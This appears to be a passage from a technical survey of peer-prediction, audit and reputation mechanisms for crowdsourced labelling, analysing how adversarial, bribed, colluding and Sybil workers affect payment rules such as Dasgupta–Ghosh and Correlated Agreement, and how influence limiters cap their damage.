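Both mechanisms need tasks with one correct answer. In their 2010 presentation, Fernández Anta and colleagues assume that a worker has a negligible chance of guessing correctly. In the bus job, a guess is right half the time and a careful label nine times in ten, so an audit distinguishes guessing from careful work much less reliably. A requester who pays everyone when she does not audit must therefore audit 2.5 times as often, with probability 0.125 instead of 0.05 when the fine equals the payment. She would also fine careful workers on one audited photograph in ten.

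Honest mistakes do even more harm to the reputation rules. After 100 audits each, one careful worker may have made seven mistakes and another 13. Differences of this size are common by chance alone, but the exponential rule gives the first worker 64 times the weight of the second. In time, a single lucky worker may decide every label, and the requester would then lose the benefit of asking a group. A base closer to 1 would shrink this gap, but the rule would also take longer to discount attackers.

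The linear rule treats those two workers almost equally, but it can fail against a large attack. Suppose one careful worker faces nine attackers who look at each photograph and report the opposite of what they see. Each attacker is right one time in ten, so together they pass about as many audits as the careful worker does. The attackers also start ahead because each of them receives the "plus one", and on average they never lose that lead.

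Attackers can also choose when to lie, which the model leaves out. If five attackers in a group of nine answer correctly until the audit rate falls to 1 per cent and then all lie, the requester accepts an average of 99 wrong answers before her next audit.

Reputations also take time to build. At an audit rate of 1 per cent, a worker who labels 50 photographs and leaves will probably never be audited. Christoforou and colleagues assume a lasting relationship with workers, which suits volunteer computing and perhaps a trained team of labellers, but not a marketplace where workers stay for only an afternoon.

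### Workers who can start again

If accounts are free, attackers will escape a bad reputation by opening new ones. Under the exponential rule, a worker who has failed five audits has a reputation of 0.03, while a new account starts at 0.5.

*A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) proposes a market where strangers' computers run AI models for pay. A dishonest owner could save money by running a smaller model than the customer ordered. The market therefore holds back each worker's earnings for a period such as seven days, and confiscates all of the held money if an audit reveals cheating. Workers with more to lose need less checking, so the market sets the audit probability in inverse proportion to the money held. With a safety factor of two and audits that catch 90 per cent of cheats, it always audits the first two jobs from a new account, and audits the tenth with a probability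 of 22 per cent. A worker doing 200 jobs a day faces about 16 audits before a full week's earnings have built up, and then about one every three days.

This discourages a rational cheat from opening a new account. It does not deter an attacker who does not care about losing the money, although the early audits would expose many of their first wrong answers.

Confiscation requires audits that almost never accuse an honest worker. Lin and Zhang prove that whether it works depends on one ratio, the rate at which audits falsely accuse honest workers divided by the rate at which they catch cheats. If honest workers will accept losing 1 per cent of their income to false accusations, and cheating saves a worker as much as the job pays, the ratio must not exceed 0.01. For yes-or-no photographs, an audit finds a mistake in one careful label in ten and one random click in two, so the ratio is 0.2 and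 honest labellers would lose at least a fifth of their income. A requester could reduce this loss by judging workers on many labels at once, but that again requires workers to stay.

Taking only part of a deposit is gentler but can undermine deterrence. Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference*, study AI services whose providers lose a fraction of their deposit each time an audit catches them cheating. Each penalty shrinks the deposit and therefore the next penalty, but cheating saves the same amount every time. A penalty just large enough to deter cheating in a single round can therefore leave persistent cheating profitable. Shang and colleagues estimate that exploiting this gap would be worth 1.5 to 8 per cent of an honest provider's earnings in the systems they examined. Taking the whole deposit at the first detected offence removes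 the gap.

### Audit committees

A requester who cannot check reports herself may be able to have other participants check them. Zhang, Parasnis and Amin (2026), in *Intervention by Polling Strategic Agents*, consider a planner such as a government agency that sets research subsidies for a network of firms. The agency repeatedly picks a firm at random, asks about its preferences and adjusts the subsidies slightly. A firm could misreport its preferences to shift the subsidies in its favour.

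A charge based on how the report changes the subsidies makes a nearly truthful report the best choice for firms that maximise their own payoff. Zhang and colleagues point out that such *strategyproof* rules, under which nobody gains by misreporting, do not necessarily restrain Byzantine participants, so they add an audit committee. The agency follows random paths from the chosen firm through the network of firms that influence one another, and the firms at the ends of those paths form the committee. Each member compares the report with the firm's publicly known effort under the original subsidies, after allowing for what the member knows about its own preferences. The agency averages these comparisons and rejects the report if the mismatch is too large.

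Each member sees only a small part of the network, so a single comparison is very noisy. The distortion that can go undetected shrinks with the square root of the number of paths, so halving it takes four times as many paths. Zhang and colleagues mention a less demanding check by the firm's immediate neighbours. It is exact when there is no noise, but the same few neighbours would sit on every committee and could more easily conspire.

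The guarantee assumes that nobody colludes and that committee members carry out the comparison as instructed. In a labelling crowd, these members would be workers too, and some would be rational or adversarial. The requester would then need to give them a reason to check carefully, without knowing the right answers herself.

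## Paying for agreement, and how many adversaries it tolerates

Payments for agreement can supply that reason if workers cannot earn them by always giving the same answer. The rule that Dasgupta and Ghosh published in 2013 prevents this for yes-or-no labels. Every worker must label several photographs so that the requester can estimate how often two workers would agree by chance.

### The Dasgupta–Ghosh rule

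Suppose Ann and Ben both label photograph 1, only Ann labels photograph 2, and only Ben labels photograph 3. Ann gains a point if their labels on photograph 1 match, and loses a point if her label on photograph 2 matches his label on photograph 3. Photographs 2 and 3 are unrelated, so the chance that those two labels match depends only on how often each worker says "bus". If both always say "bus", Ann gains one point and loses one, for a total of zero.

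Now take a harder batch than before, in which half of the photographs show a bus but a careful worker is right only four times in five. Errors are independent. Two careful workers agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Their labels on unrelated photographs match half the time. If Ben is careful, Ann's average score per photograph depends on what she does:

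- Looking and telling the truth earns 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18.
- Answering at random earns 0.50 − 0.50 = 0.
- Looking and reporting the opposite earns 0.32 − 0.50 = −0.18.

Truth-telling is therefore an equilibrium if a point is worth enough money to cover the effort. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that no other equilibrium pays more, as long as workers treat all photographs alike and each is right more than half the time when they look. Workers may differ in accuracy, and the requester doesn't need to know how accurate each one is. Workers earn the same in one other equilibrium, where they all look and then report the opposite of what they see. Dasgupta and Ghosh consider it unnatural and risky for workers.

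The requester must assign the photographs so that each label counts towards deductions as often as towards rewards. If it counted towards deductions less often, a worker could gain by guessing the more common answer, and if it counted towards them more often, she might gain by reversing her answer. She also must not be able to tell which photographs her peers label less accurately, or she could put less effort into those.

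For other batches, the average score of a truthful worker is

2π(1 − π)(2p − 1)(2q − 1),

where π is the share of photographs that show a bus, p is her accuracy and q is her peer's. The score is zero if either of them guesses. It also shrinks when one label is rare. If only one photograph in 100 shows a bus, truth earns 0.007 points instead of 0.18, so a requester who is looking for something rare must pay about 25 times as much per point.

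Scores are noisy too. Over 100 photographs, a careful worker in the harder batch averages 18 points, with a standard deviation of about seven. Someone who clicks at random averages zero, with a similar spread, and would outscore the careful worker about one time in 30.

### Adversaries among the peers

Ann's score also depends on whether Ben is an attacker. *Incentives for Federated Learning* (Liu and Wei, 2020) is about paying people for classifiers they train on their own data, but the mathematics for yes-or-no labels is the same. It shows that a worker's average score against a peer equals her score against the true labels, multiplied by one minus the sum of the peer's two error rates. These error rates are the share of buses the peer misses and the share of other photographs the peer calls a bus.

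Ann would score 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 against the true labels. A careful peer's two error rates are both 0.2, so the multiplier is 0.6 and her score is 0.18, as before. If the peer is an attacker who reverses what they see, the two error rates are both 0.8, so the multiplier is −0.6 and her score is −0.18.

Attackers who pool their signals can do more damage. Ten attackers who are each right 80% of the time can identify the correct answer for about 98% of photographs by majority vote. If they know the answer every time and always report the opposite, both error rates are 1, the multiplier is −1 and Ann scores −0.30 with one of them as her peer. Her overall score is the average over all her possible peers, of whom a share α are adversarial.

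| What the attackers do | Average score for truth | Score at α = 0.1 | Score at α = 0.3 | Truth stops being best at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at random, or always "bus" | 0.18(1 − α) | 0.162 | 0.126 | Never, unless all peers are attackers |
| Reverse their own signals | 0.18(1 − 2α) | 0.144 | 0.072 | α = 0.5 |
| Pool their signals and reverse the result | 0.18(1 − α) − 0.30α | 0.132 | 0.036 | α = 0.375 |

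Attackers therefore reduce what other workers earn by being careful, as well as adding wrong labels to the data. Beyond the thresholds in the last column, Ann's score for truthful labels is negative, so she would earn more by reversing her labels. Rational workers would then join the attack even if they had no wish to spoil the result.

Unlike the threshold of one half, the threshold for pooled attacks depends on how accurate workers are. It equals (2p − 1)/(2p) when all careful workers have accuracy p, so difficult labelling jobs, where workers are less accurate, are easier to disrupt. At 90 per cent accuracy the rule withstands a pooled attack by up to 44 per cent of peers, but at 60 per cent accuracy it withstands only 17 per cent.

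Liu and Wei state that their payments can withstand manipulation by up to half the population. This figure assumes that honest participants have the best possible classifiers, so attackers have no better information to reverse. In a labelling crowd, attackers who pool their information know more than any single worker, so it is safer to plan for the lower threshold.

Liu and Wei also tested their payments with simulated attackers making up 30 per cent of the participants. They had a classifier misreport more and more of its predictions and checked whether its score fell. The score fell on images of handwritten digits, which their classifiers labelled almost perfectly. It also fell on small colour photographs, where the two classifiers were right 62 and 77 per cent of the time, but it fluctuated more. These tasks have ten labels, so the yes-or-no thresholds do not apply exactly, but the difference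 is in the direction we would expect from the formula.

Subtracting chance agreement protects the requester from a simple attack in which the attackers always answer "bus" without looking. If she uses plain matching, a lazy worker who does the same matches every attacker, while a truthful worker matches them half the time. Once attackers exceed 26 per cent of peers, answering truthfully is no longer a worker's best choice, even if looking takes no effort. Under the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule, such attackers add nothing to anyone's score, because the rule subtracts every point that a lazy worker gains from them.

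### What the attack adds to the bill

All these thresholds leave out the cost of effort. If looking at a photograph costs Ann one cent, a point must be worth at least 5.6 cents to make looking worthwhile when there are no attackers. The minimum rises to 7.6 cents with a pooled attack by 10 per cent of peers, 28 cents with 30 per cent, and 83 cents with 35 per cent. A requester can therefore restore the incentive to look by paying more per point, but the payment needed rises steeply well before the share of attackers reaches the threshold.

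Her average payment need not rise as fast, because each truthful worker also collects fewer points. However, some scores are negative, and payments usually cannot be. Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest adding one point to every score so that nobody owes money. With 10 per cent attackers, this raises the average payment from one cent a photograph to 8.6 cents, far above the usual rate.

A cheaper solution is to total each worker's points over a large batch and pay nothing if the total is negative. Over 1,000 photographs with the same attackers, a careful worker averages 132 points and almost never ends below zero. A random clicker's total is equally likely to be positive or negative, so cancelling negative totals gives random clickers about nine points on average. Raising the value of a point from 7.6 to about 8.1 cents makes up for this, and the requester then pays a careful worker about 1.1 cents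 a photograph. Like reputations, this needs workers who stay for a long batch.

### An equilibrium that pays too little

Even a few attackers can remove the rule's other advantage, that no equilibrium pays more than truth-telling. Suppose 10 per cent of the crowd pool their signals and report the opposite, and everyone else is rational. If the rational workers tell the truth, each earns 0.132 points a photograph. If they all reverse their labels, they match each other just as often and also match the attackers, so each earns 0.192. Truth-telling remains an equilibrium, but the rational workers would earn more if they all switched.

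The difference between the two grows as 0.6α. Under the labelling model's definition of ε-informed truthfulness, ε would have to be at least 0.06 points here, a third of what truthful reporting earns when there are no attackers. Rational workers may never settle on reversing everything, because that would take strange coordination, but a requester who wants a guarantee cannot assume they won't.

Honest workers help because they don't switch. In a crowd of 20 honest, 70 rational and 10 adversarial workers, a rational worker earns about 0.13 points if the rational workers all report truthfully and about 0.12 if they all reverse their labels. Truthful reporting pays best again once honest workers outnumber pooled attackers by more than five to three.

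Honest workers can also stop laziness from being an equilibrium, as in the earlier bus crowd. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that any chance of being compared with a trusted rater, however small, is enough, even if the requester does not know who the trusted raters are. Pooled attackers raise the payment needed. In the harder batch, with 20 honest workers, ten pooled attackers and 70 lazy rational workers, a point would have to be worth more than 1.60 dollars to cover one cent of effort for the first lazy worker who starts looking.

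### A safety margin for any rule

The thresholds so far come from particular attacks on one payment rule. Zhao and colleagues use an argument that covers every attack on a family of rules in which a worker's pay is the average of her scores against each of the other n − 1 workers.

Write δ for the safety margin described earlier, the least that an honest worker expects to gain, and anyone else to lose, when all the others are honest. Suppose that every score lies between −N and N. A peer who turns malicious can change one of her scores by at most 2N, for instance from N to −N. Her average pay then shifts by at most

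2N/(n − 1).

Up to δ(n − 1)/(2N) malicious peers can therefore shift the payment by no more than δ. Honest workers still lose no money, and workers who use any other strategy make none.

With δ = 1 cent, N = 5 cents and 100 peers, each malicious peer shifts the average by at most a tenth of a cent, so the rule tolerates ten of them. Multiplying every payment by ten would not raise this number, because it depends on the ratio of the margin (δ) to the largest reward or fine (N), which would stay the same.

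The argument is much more conservative than the thresholds for particular attacks. In the harder batch, the best payments for yes-or-no labels tolerate only seven malicious peers in 100, even if looking takes no effort. One reason is that the argument assumes each malicious peer does the worst possible thing to this worker after every signal. Malicious workers could not do this under Zhao and colleagues' assumption that they cannot see other people's signals or reports. The argument also requires dishonest workers to lose money, whereas a requester might be content if they just earned less than honest ones.

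### Widening the margin

Zhao and colleagues find the best payments with a *linear programme*, a standard method for minimising a quantity when all the conditions on it are sums of the unknowns with fixed weights. The unknowns are the payments for each possible pair of reports. The programme fixes δ and finds the smallest N for which the following conditions hold:

- No payment is larger than N in either direction.
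- After every possible observation, an honest report earns on average at least the cost of looking plus δ.
- After every possible observation, any other report earns at most the cost of looking minus δ.
- A report made without looking loses at least δ on average.

For the harder batch, with an effort cost of one cent and a margin of one cent, the solution pays about 7.3 cents for a match and charges 9.3 cents for a mismatch. On average, a careful worker earns two cents before the cost of effort, and a lazy one loses one cent. This scheme tolerates five malicious peers in 100. Raising the margin to ten cents makes the cost of effort matter less and increases the tolerance to seven, but a match then pays 48 cents and a mismatch costs 68. Raising the payments and charges further cannot increase the tolerance to eight.

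Workers' accuracy makes a larger difference to how many adversaries the rule tolerates. If workers are right nine times in ten, as in the original bus job, the limit is 12 malicious peers in 100. If they are right only six times in ten, the rule cannot tolerate even one. A worker's own signal then reveals so little about what her peers saw that the payments must be very large to reward her for looking.

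The programme also requires the probability of each possible observation by a peer, given the worker's own observation. Errors in these probabilities use up the same margin that protects against malicious workers. With δ = 1 and N = 5, the margin covers either ten malicious peers in 100 or an error of ten percentage points in the assumed probabilities. An error of four points would leave room for six malicious peers in 100.

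A requester can easily make such an error. Suppose she assumes 80 per cent accuracy and charges 9.3 cents for a mismatch, but her workers are right only 75 per cent of the time. Two of them then agree with probability 0.625 instead of 0.68. That difference of 0.055 alone exceeds the error the guarantee covers, although an honest worker would still earn a fraction of a cent.

Mistakes about how often each kind of item occurs can do even more harm, because they distort what a worker infers from a rare observation. If the rarest observation occurs on one item in 20, Zhao and colleagues' theorem for this kind of mistake allows an error of only a quarter of a percentage point at the same margin. The Dasgupta–Ghosh rule avoids the problem by estimating chance agreement from the reports, but the requester gives up control over the margin.

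### Why a third label causes trouble

The simple subtraction and its thresholds work only when there are two labels. Suppose the requester now wants to separate buses from long-distance coaches. A quarter of the photographs show a bus, a quarter show a coach and half show neither. Workers always recognise "neither", but they tell a bus from a coach correctly only seven times in ten.

For each pair of labels, the table gives the probability that two careful workers report that pair for the same photograph, minus the probability that they report it for unrelated photographs.

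| First worker | Second worker: bus | Second worker: coach | Second worker: neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | +0.0825 | +0.0425 | −0.125 |
| Coach | +0.0425 | +0.0825 | −0.125 |
| Neither | −0.125 | −0.125 | +0.25 |

The simple rule pays only for exact matches, so truthful workers earn 0.415 points, the sum of the diagonal. If all the workers call every coach a bus, they always agree and earn 0.50, but the requester loses the distinction she paid for. A worker who did this alone would earn only 0.375, so truth is still an equilibrium, but not the best-paid one. Merging the labels also saves workers the effort of telling coaches from buses.

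Shnayder and colleagues show that the simple rule keeps its guarantee if seeing any one label makes every other label less likely for a peer. The condition holds for clearly distinct answers, such as whether an animal swims, flies or walks. But it fails for "ape" and "monkey", and usually for grades, since a student who gives an essay one mark out of five has reason to expect another student to give it one or two.

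They checked the condition on 325,523 marks that students on a large online-course platform gave each other on 104 questions. The condition held for about a third of the questions with three possible marks and for none of those with more. They could see only the marks students reported, so they had to assume these were close to what the students really thought.

Attackers can also target the hardest distinction. Suppose the simple rule is in use, and pooled attackers label "neither" correctly but swap buses and coaches. When a careful worker sees a bus, an honest peer reports "bus" 58 per cent of the time, but an attacker does so only 30 per cent of the time. Once attackers make up more than 29 per cent of her peers, she earns more by reporting "coach". Half of the attackers' labels are still right, so they look better than people who answer at random.

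### Correlated Agreement

Shnayder and colleagues fixed the simple rule in 2016 with a method called *Correlated Agreement*. The requester awards a point when two labels on the same photograph have a plus sign in the table, even if the labels differ, so "bus" and "coach" now count as agreeing. The requester deducts a point when two labels on unrelated photographs form such a pair.

For the proof, let Δ(i, j) be the table's entry when one worker sees i and the other sees j, and let S(a, b) be the point, 1 or 0, that the requester awards when they report a and b. The average score is the sum of Δ(i, j) × S(a, b) over all pairs of signals. Since S lies between 0 and 1, this sum can't exceed the total of the table's positive entries, which truth-telling achieves. A worker who always gives the same answer earns zero, because the entries for each of a peer's signals add up to zero.

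In the example, truth now earns 0.50 points, the same as merging the labels, because "bus" and "coach" have the same pattern of plus and minus signs. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) states the condition for truth to be strictly better than any other answer when peers are truthful: no two rows and no two columns may have the same signs. Marks out of five can meet this condition, because a mark of one goes with one and two, while a mark of two goes with one, two and three. Roughly half of the 104 questions met it.

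A requester who cares about the difference between buses and coaches might do better with the *peer truth serum*, which pays more for matching on a rarer label. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) groups it with plain matching, the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule and Correlated Agreement. The serum needs a weaker condition, that a worker who sees a coach expects more peers to say "coach" than a worker who sees a bus does. If a match pays one point divided by the label's frequency, truthful reporting earns 2.16 points in the example and merging the two labels earns 2. The incentives depend on estimating those frequencies well, which requires many reports.

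Correlated Agreement needs only the signs in the table, and a requester who does not know them can estimate them from the reports. She splits the tasks at random into two halves and uses the signs from each half to score the other. Shnayder and colleagues show that workers gain very little by trying to influence the estimates, because even if they could choose which pairs of labels earn points, no choice would pay them more than reporting truthfully and being scored with the true signs. The number of tasks needed to guarantee that they gain at most ε grows with the cube of the number of labels and with 1/ε².

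None of this covers adversaries. Shnayder and colleagues assume that workers care only about how their reports affect their pay. They say this rules out someone who misreports a restaurant's quality to bring it more customers. In the bus and coach example, an attacker who swaps the two labels on every photograph gets full pay under Correlated Agreement. The swaps don't reduce anyone else's pay, so the incentives still hold, but the requester gets wrong labels.

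A similar problem arises when workers differ, because the signs may not be the same for every pair. Estimating them separately for 100 workers would require 4,950 tables. *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Users* (Agarwal, Mandal and colleagues, 2020) instead groups workers who report in similar ways and estimates one table for each pair of groups. One hypothetical group, the "contrarian" workers, swaps good grades for bad ones. The requester might learn to award points when a contrarian's "E" is paired with an accurate grader's "A", since one predicts the other.

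This would protect accurate graders from losing pay to attackers who always reverse their reports, but it would also pay those attackers in full. An attacker who changed tactics between essays would be harder to place in a group, and Agarwal and colleagues do not claim to protect against that.

### Workers who see more than they can report

All these rules assume that a worker's private impression is one of the labels. But a person who reads an essay forms a much finer judgement and then has to turn it into "satisfactory" or "unsatisfactory". In *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025) study workers whose impression of each essay is a number, and who label the essay "satisfactory" if that number is above a threshold. The requester announces the threshold, and the workers then decide whether to use it.

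In the main example, essay quality follows a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation one, and each grader sees the quality plus an independent error with the same standard deviation. Suppose the requester pays graders only for matching a peer and sets the bar for passing at 0.1. A grader who sees 0.11 should pass the essay, but only 48 per cent of her peers would pass it, so failing it pays slightly better. If graders just above the bar start to fail essays, the bar effectively rises, and graders just above the new bar then have the same reason to fail essays, until everybody fails everything. If the bar starts below zero, the same process lowers it until everybody passes everything.

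The only equilibrium at which the labels still carry information is a bar of exactly zero. It is *unstable*, meaning that a small disturbance sends the graders away from it. In a model with only two signals, plain matching would have made truth an equilibrium at 0.1 as well. Frongillo and colleagues do not include attackers, but because the equilibrium is unstable, a few attackers who fail every essay would be enough to start the drift from zero.

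The Dasgupta–Ghosh rule does better, but it gives the requester little choice over where to set the bar. A grader now compares how likely a peer is to pass this essay with how often peers pass essays in general. Suppose the requester wants a high standard and sets the bar at 1, so that 24 per cent of essays pass. A grader whose impression of an essay is exactly 1 thinks a peer would pass it with probability 34 per cent. That is above the usual rate, so she expects to earn more by passing it. If everyone else keeps to 1, her best choice is to pass anything above about 0.27. As graders adjust, the bar falls towards zero, where half of all essays pass.

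That equilibrium is stable, so graders return to it after a small disturbance. Attackers who fail every essay do not move it, since the deduction cancels their effect. But the requester cannot choose what "satisfactory" means, because the distribution of quality determines where the bar settles. In other examples, with lopsided distributions, it settled somewhere other than zero.

Frongillo and colleagues find the same kind of limit in two more elaborate payment rules for yes-or-no reports, and in Correlated Agreement when workers see more than the available labels can express. The older proofs still hold for workers who see only the labels, but for workers with finer impressions, most of the thresholds a requester might announce are not equilibria.

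They propose that the requester ask for more detail than she needs. Graders choose between low, medium and high, and she pays them by Correlated Agreement, then converts their answers to pass or fail. In the bell-curve example, this gives her more stable bars to choose from than any of the yes-or-no rules they studied.

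## What payments do to attackers, bribed workers and colluding groups

An adversarial worker ignores the payment, so no payment rule can persuade such a worker to tell the truth. Payments still limit the damage in three ways. They stop rational workers from adding more wrong labels. They make lying cost money, which matters when someone would give up only a limited amount for a wrong result or has to bribe others to get it. And if the requester keeps a record of how useful each worker's reports have been, she can cap the influence of anyone who misreports.

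### Stopping the damage from spreading

In the original bus job, 10 of the 100 workers are adversarial and 70 are rational. If a flat fee leads the rational workers to click at random, the attackers get much closer to controlling the vote, even though no one has joined them. On a typical photograph, 14 attackers who always give the wrong label would then be enough to outvote the correct label, compared with 45 if everyone except the attackers looks at the photograph.

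This protection fails when there are so many attackers that the other workers no longer earn the most by telling the truth. In the harder batch, where careful workers are right four times in five, this happens under the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule when pooled attackers rise from 37 to 38 in 100. With 37, the other workers, if rational, still tell the truth, and about half of the labels on a typical photograph are wrong. With 38, they earn more by reporting the opposite of what they see, and if they all do so, about 88% of the labels are wrong.

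### The price of a lie

Many people who want a wrong result have only a limited amount to gain from it. Jurca and Faltings (2009), in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, mention authors who posted fake reviews on Amazon to sell their own books. Such people, like workers who take bribes, are rational but have an outside interest as well as their pay. They lie when the outside gain is larger than the pay they lose.

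In the harder batch, a truthful label earns an average of 0.18 points and a reversed one loses 0.18, so a briber must offer a worker more than the equivalent of 0.36 points to lie. If a point is worth 5.6 cents, which just covers the effort of looking, the bribe must exceed about two cents.

Jurca and Faltings let the designer choose this price in advance by setting a margin Λ, the minimum by which an honest rating must earn more on average than a false one. In their example, Alice rates a plumber on a website that pays for a rating only if it matches another customer's. The site pays $1.54 for a positive match and $2.62 for a negative one, because Alice expects most plumbers to do good work and so expects fewer negative matches. Whether her experience was good or bad, an honest rating earns her a dollar more on average than a false one. An honest rating costs the site about $1.41 on average,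 and this cost rises in proportion to Λ, so deterring someone who would gain $100 from a false rating would require paying about $141 for every rating.

The requester is at a disadvantage because she pays for every label, while a briber may need to buy only a few. To raise the price of a lie to one dollar in the harder batch, she would have to pay an average of 50 cents for each truthful label. With 100 workers and 1,000 photographs, that comes to $50,000. A briber could overturn the majority on a single photograph by paying 38 workers slightly more than a dollar each.

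The bribe may cost even less, because under an agreement rule each bribed worker makes the next one cheaper. If a share f of a worker's peers will say "no bus" on this photograph whatever they see, a worker who sees a bus loses

0.36 − 1.36f

points by saying "no bus" as well. The loss disappears once f reaches about 26 per cent. A briber could therefore promise 38 workers to make up any loss and add a cent each. If they all believe the promise and accept, there is no loss to make up, and the briber pays 38 cents. Dasgupta and Ghosh's guarantee does not cover this attack, since it assumes that workers treat all photographs alike. Payments based on gold questions or audits keep their deterrent effect, because bribed peers cannot change the right answer.

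*Resilient Alerting Protocols for Blockchains* (2026) calls a warning system *σ-bribery resistant* if it always publishes a needed warning when the adversary can spend at most σ on bribes. A requester could similarly rate a labelling job by the smallest bribe that would change a label she cares about. However large that amount is, it does not protect her from someone whose outside interest has no limit.

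### Experts with a stake in the decision

Bribery is easier to analyse when payments can depend on what later happens. Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023), in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, imagine a city that asks experts how likely a severe flood is within five years. The city will invest 30 million dollars in flood barriers, plus up to 100 million more in proportion to the experts' average forecast. After five years, it pays each expert according to how accurate their forecast was.

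Some experts may have ties to a construction company, or own property that would lose value if the city built the barriers. Wüthrich and colleagues prove that no payment rule with a finite budget can then guarantee an undistorted decision, unless the city ignores the forecasts. This is because overstating the risk by an amount d reduces an expert's expected pay in proportion to d², but the benefit from a larger investment grows in proportion to d, so the benefit exceeds the loss when d is small enough.

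With 20 experts and a budget of 5 million dollars, an expert who gains 0.1 per cent of whatever the city invests does best to overstate the risk by six percentage points. That adds $300,000 to the investment. More generally, the distortion is roughly proportional to

(γ / β) × (ℓ² / n),

where γ is the experts' total outside interest, β is the budget, ℓ is how strongly the decision responds to the average forecast, and n is the number of experts. Doubling the budget halves the distortion. Doubling the number of experts does too, but only if the new ones have no outside interests of their own. Wüthrich and colleagues add that spreading the same budget over more experts gives each of them less reason to work hard on the forecast.

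A yes-or-no label is safer in one respect, because nobody can report "bus" slightly falsely. Any lie loses the full 0.36 points, so a small outside interest doesn't lead workers to lie. Decisions that jump at a threshold are less safe when experts report probabilities. If the city builds a bridge only when the forecast reaches 80 per cent, the worst-case distortion is at least a sixteenth of the jump, however large the budget.

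The city can do better when the outside interest comes from a briber who has to make a profit. Suppose a construction company earns 5 per cent of the investment and offers one expert 0.1 per cent of it. The bribe costs the company at least $30,000, because the city will invest at least $30 million in any case. The extra $300,000 of investment earns the company only $15,000, so the bribe would lose money. If the city's budget were $2 million, the same bribe would add $750,000 to the investment and earn the company $37,500, which could make the bribe worthwhile.

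Wüthrich and colleagues calculate that a budget of $100 million divided by the number of experts is enough to make every such bribe unprofitable. The budget is then $100 million for one expert, $5 million for 20 and $1 million for 100.

This result depends on the model's assumption that a bribe is always a share of the investment, which means the company also pays for the $30 million that it did not influence. If the company could see each forecast and pay for a particular one, bribery would be far cheaper. An expert who believed that the risk was zero but reported a risk of 100% would lose about $42,000 in expected pay, and the company would gain $250,000. A city with 20 experts therefore has good reason to keep their individual forecasts secret.

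### Clients who want to do harm

A payment rule can also expose attackers it does not deter. *Obtaining Reliable Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms* (Jurca and Faltings, 2007) studies clients who regularly buy from the same business and then report on the service. Before a client reports, the business can admit a failure and refund the payment. If it claims success and the client complains, one of them must be lying. The system then fines the client a small amount and records the complaint, so the business loses future customers.

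A malicious client gains an outside payoff from each false complaint, perhaps because a competitor is paying for it. A fine larger than that payoff would deter them, but it would also discourage justified complaints. With a smaller fine, the first false complaint reveals that the client is malicious, because the business knows the service was good and that neither a rational nor an honest client would complain about it. From then on, the business makes no effort for that client and refunds the payment. The system records nothing against a business that refunds, so each malicious client can do damage only once.

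Attackers can pass off false complaints as honest mistakes. A business will keep serving a client who sometimes complains by mistake, as long as the client remains profitable. If an order brings in one dollar of profit and a complaint costs 20 dollars, the business can tolerate mistaken complaints on up to 5 per cent of orders. An attacker can then complain falsely at about the same rate. Jurca and Faltings suggest better reporting forms, since fewer honest mistakes would give attackers less opportunity to complain falsely.

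This protection needs two things that requesters usually lack. The business knows the truth about every order, but a requester knows it only for gold questions and audited labels. Jurca and Faltings also assume that clients cannot easily change their identity. An attacker who can open new accounts for free can lie once from each without being punished.

### Limiting each worker's influence

Reputation can restrain even attackers who don't care about money, if it determines how much their reports count. The audit-based rules described earlier use reputation this way, but an attacker can earn a good reputation and then start to lie. *Elicitation and Aggregation of Crowd Information* (Radanovic, 2016) shows that total harm can grow without limit if the requester uses a worker's reports only while the worker's reputation is above a threshold. An attacker can send helpful reports while below the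 threshold, when the requester ignores them, and harmful ones while above it.

Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, outline a better approach for systems that recommend products to users. Their *influence limiter*, which dates from 2007, publishes a running estimate and updates it after each report:

1. A worker's reputation decides how far their report can move the estimate. With a reputation of 0.1, it moves the estimate a tenth as far as a fully trusted worker's report would. With a reputation of 1 or more, it has its full effect.
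2. When a trusted report arrives, the system works out whether each earlier report pointed the estimate in a better or worse direction.
3. It raises or lowers each worker's reputation accordingly, in proportion to the influence that the worker had.

An attacker therefore has to earn reputation by improving the estimate before doing harm. Doing harm uses up that reputation, so the attacker can do only as much as the reputation already earned allows.

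Radanovic found the original method too slow for complicated estimates, because the number of calculations roughly doubles with each report. In his version, the system randomly decides whether to use a report in full or ignore it. It uses a report from a worker with reputation ρ with probability ρ/(1 + ρ). The system later scores the report between −1 and 1, according to how much it improved or worsened the estimate, or would have if it had not been ignored. It then multiplies the worker's reputation by 1 + η × score, where η is at most one half and controls how fast reputations change.

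He proves that the expected total harm from any worker, whatever their strategy and however long they stay, is less than

ρ₀ / η,

where ρ₀ is the starting reputation and one unit is the most harm that a single report can do. With ρ₀ = 0.1 and η = 0.5, the limit is 0.2. An attacker who tells the most damaging lie every time does about 0.19 units of harm in total. Another attacker might begin with 11 helpful reports, each of which improves the estimate by half a unit if the system uses it. These contribute about 1.41 units on average, and all the worst possible lies that follow take away about 1.40.

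The limit counts every report equally, so an attacker could still help with 11 unimportant photographs to damage an important one. Radanovic also assumes that an attacker's reports do not greatly change how useful later workers' reports are.

An attacker can weaken this protection by creating new accounts, because the limit applies to each account separately. With 1,000 fake accounts, the possible harm rises from 0.2 units to 200. The requester can bring it back down by giving every new account a starting reputation of 0.0001, but honest newcomers then have to wait longer before their reports count. If each report improves the estimate by half a unit, a newcomer needs 42 reports to reach a reputation of 1 from 0.0001, compared with 11 from 0.1.

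Some loss of this kind is unavoidable. A research summary from IGERT, a US graduate training programme, describes a 2008 proof of this by Resnick and Sami. In the worst case, any recommender system that withstands n fake raters must discard information from each genuine rater, and the amount grows with the logarithm of n.

Both versions of the influence limiter need trusted reports, because without them attackers who outnumber everyone else could make their own errors look like improvements. Radanovic's example is air-pollution monitoring, where a few accurate sensors on public transport could check many private ones. In a labelling job, the trusted reports would have to come from audits or gold questions.

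Radanovic's system pays workers according to their scores, so a rational worker earns most by improving the estimate as much as possible. If attackers have pushed the estimate too low, a worker may earn more by exaggerating upward than by reporting what they saw, and the requester benefits too.

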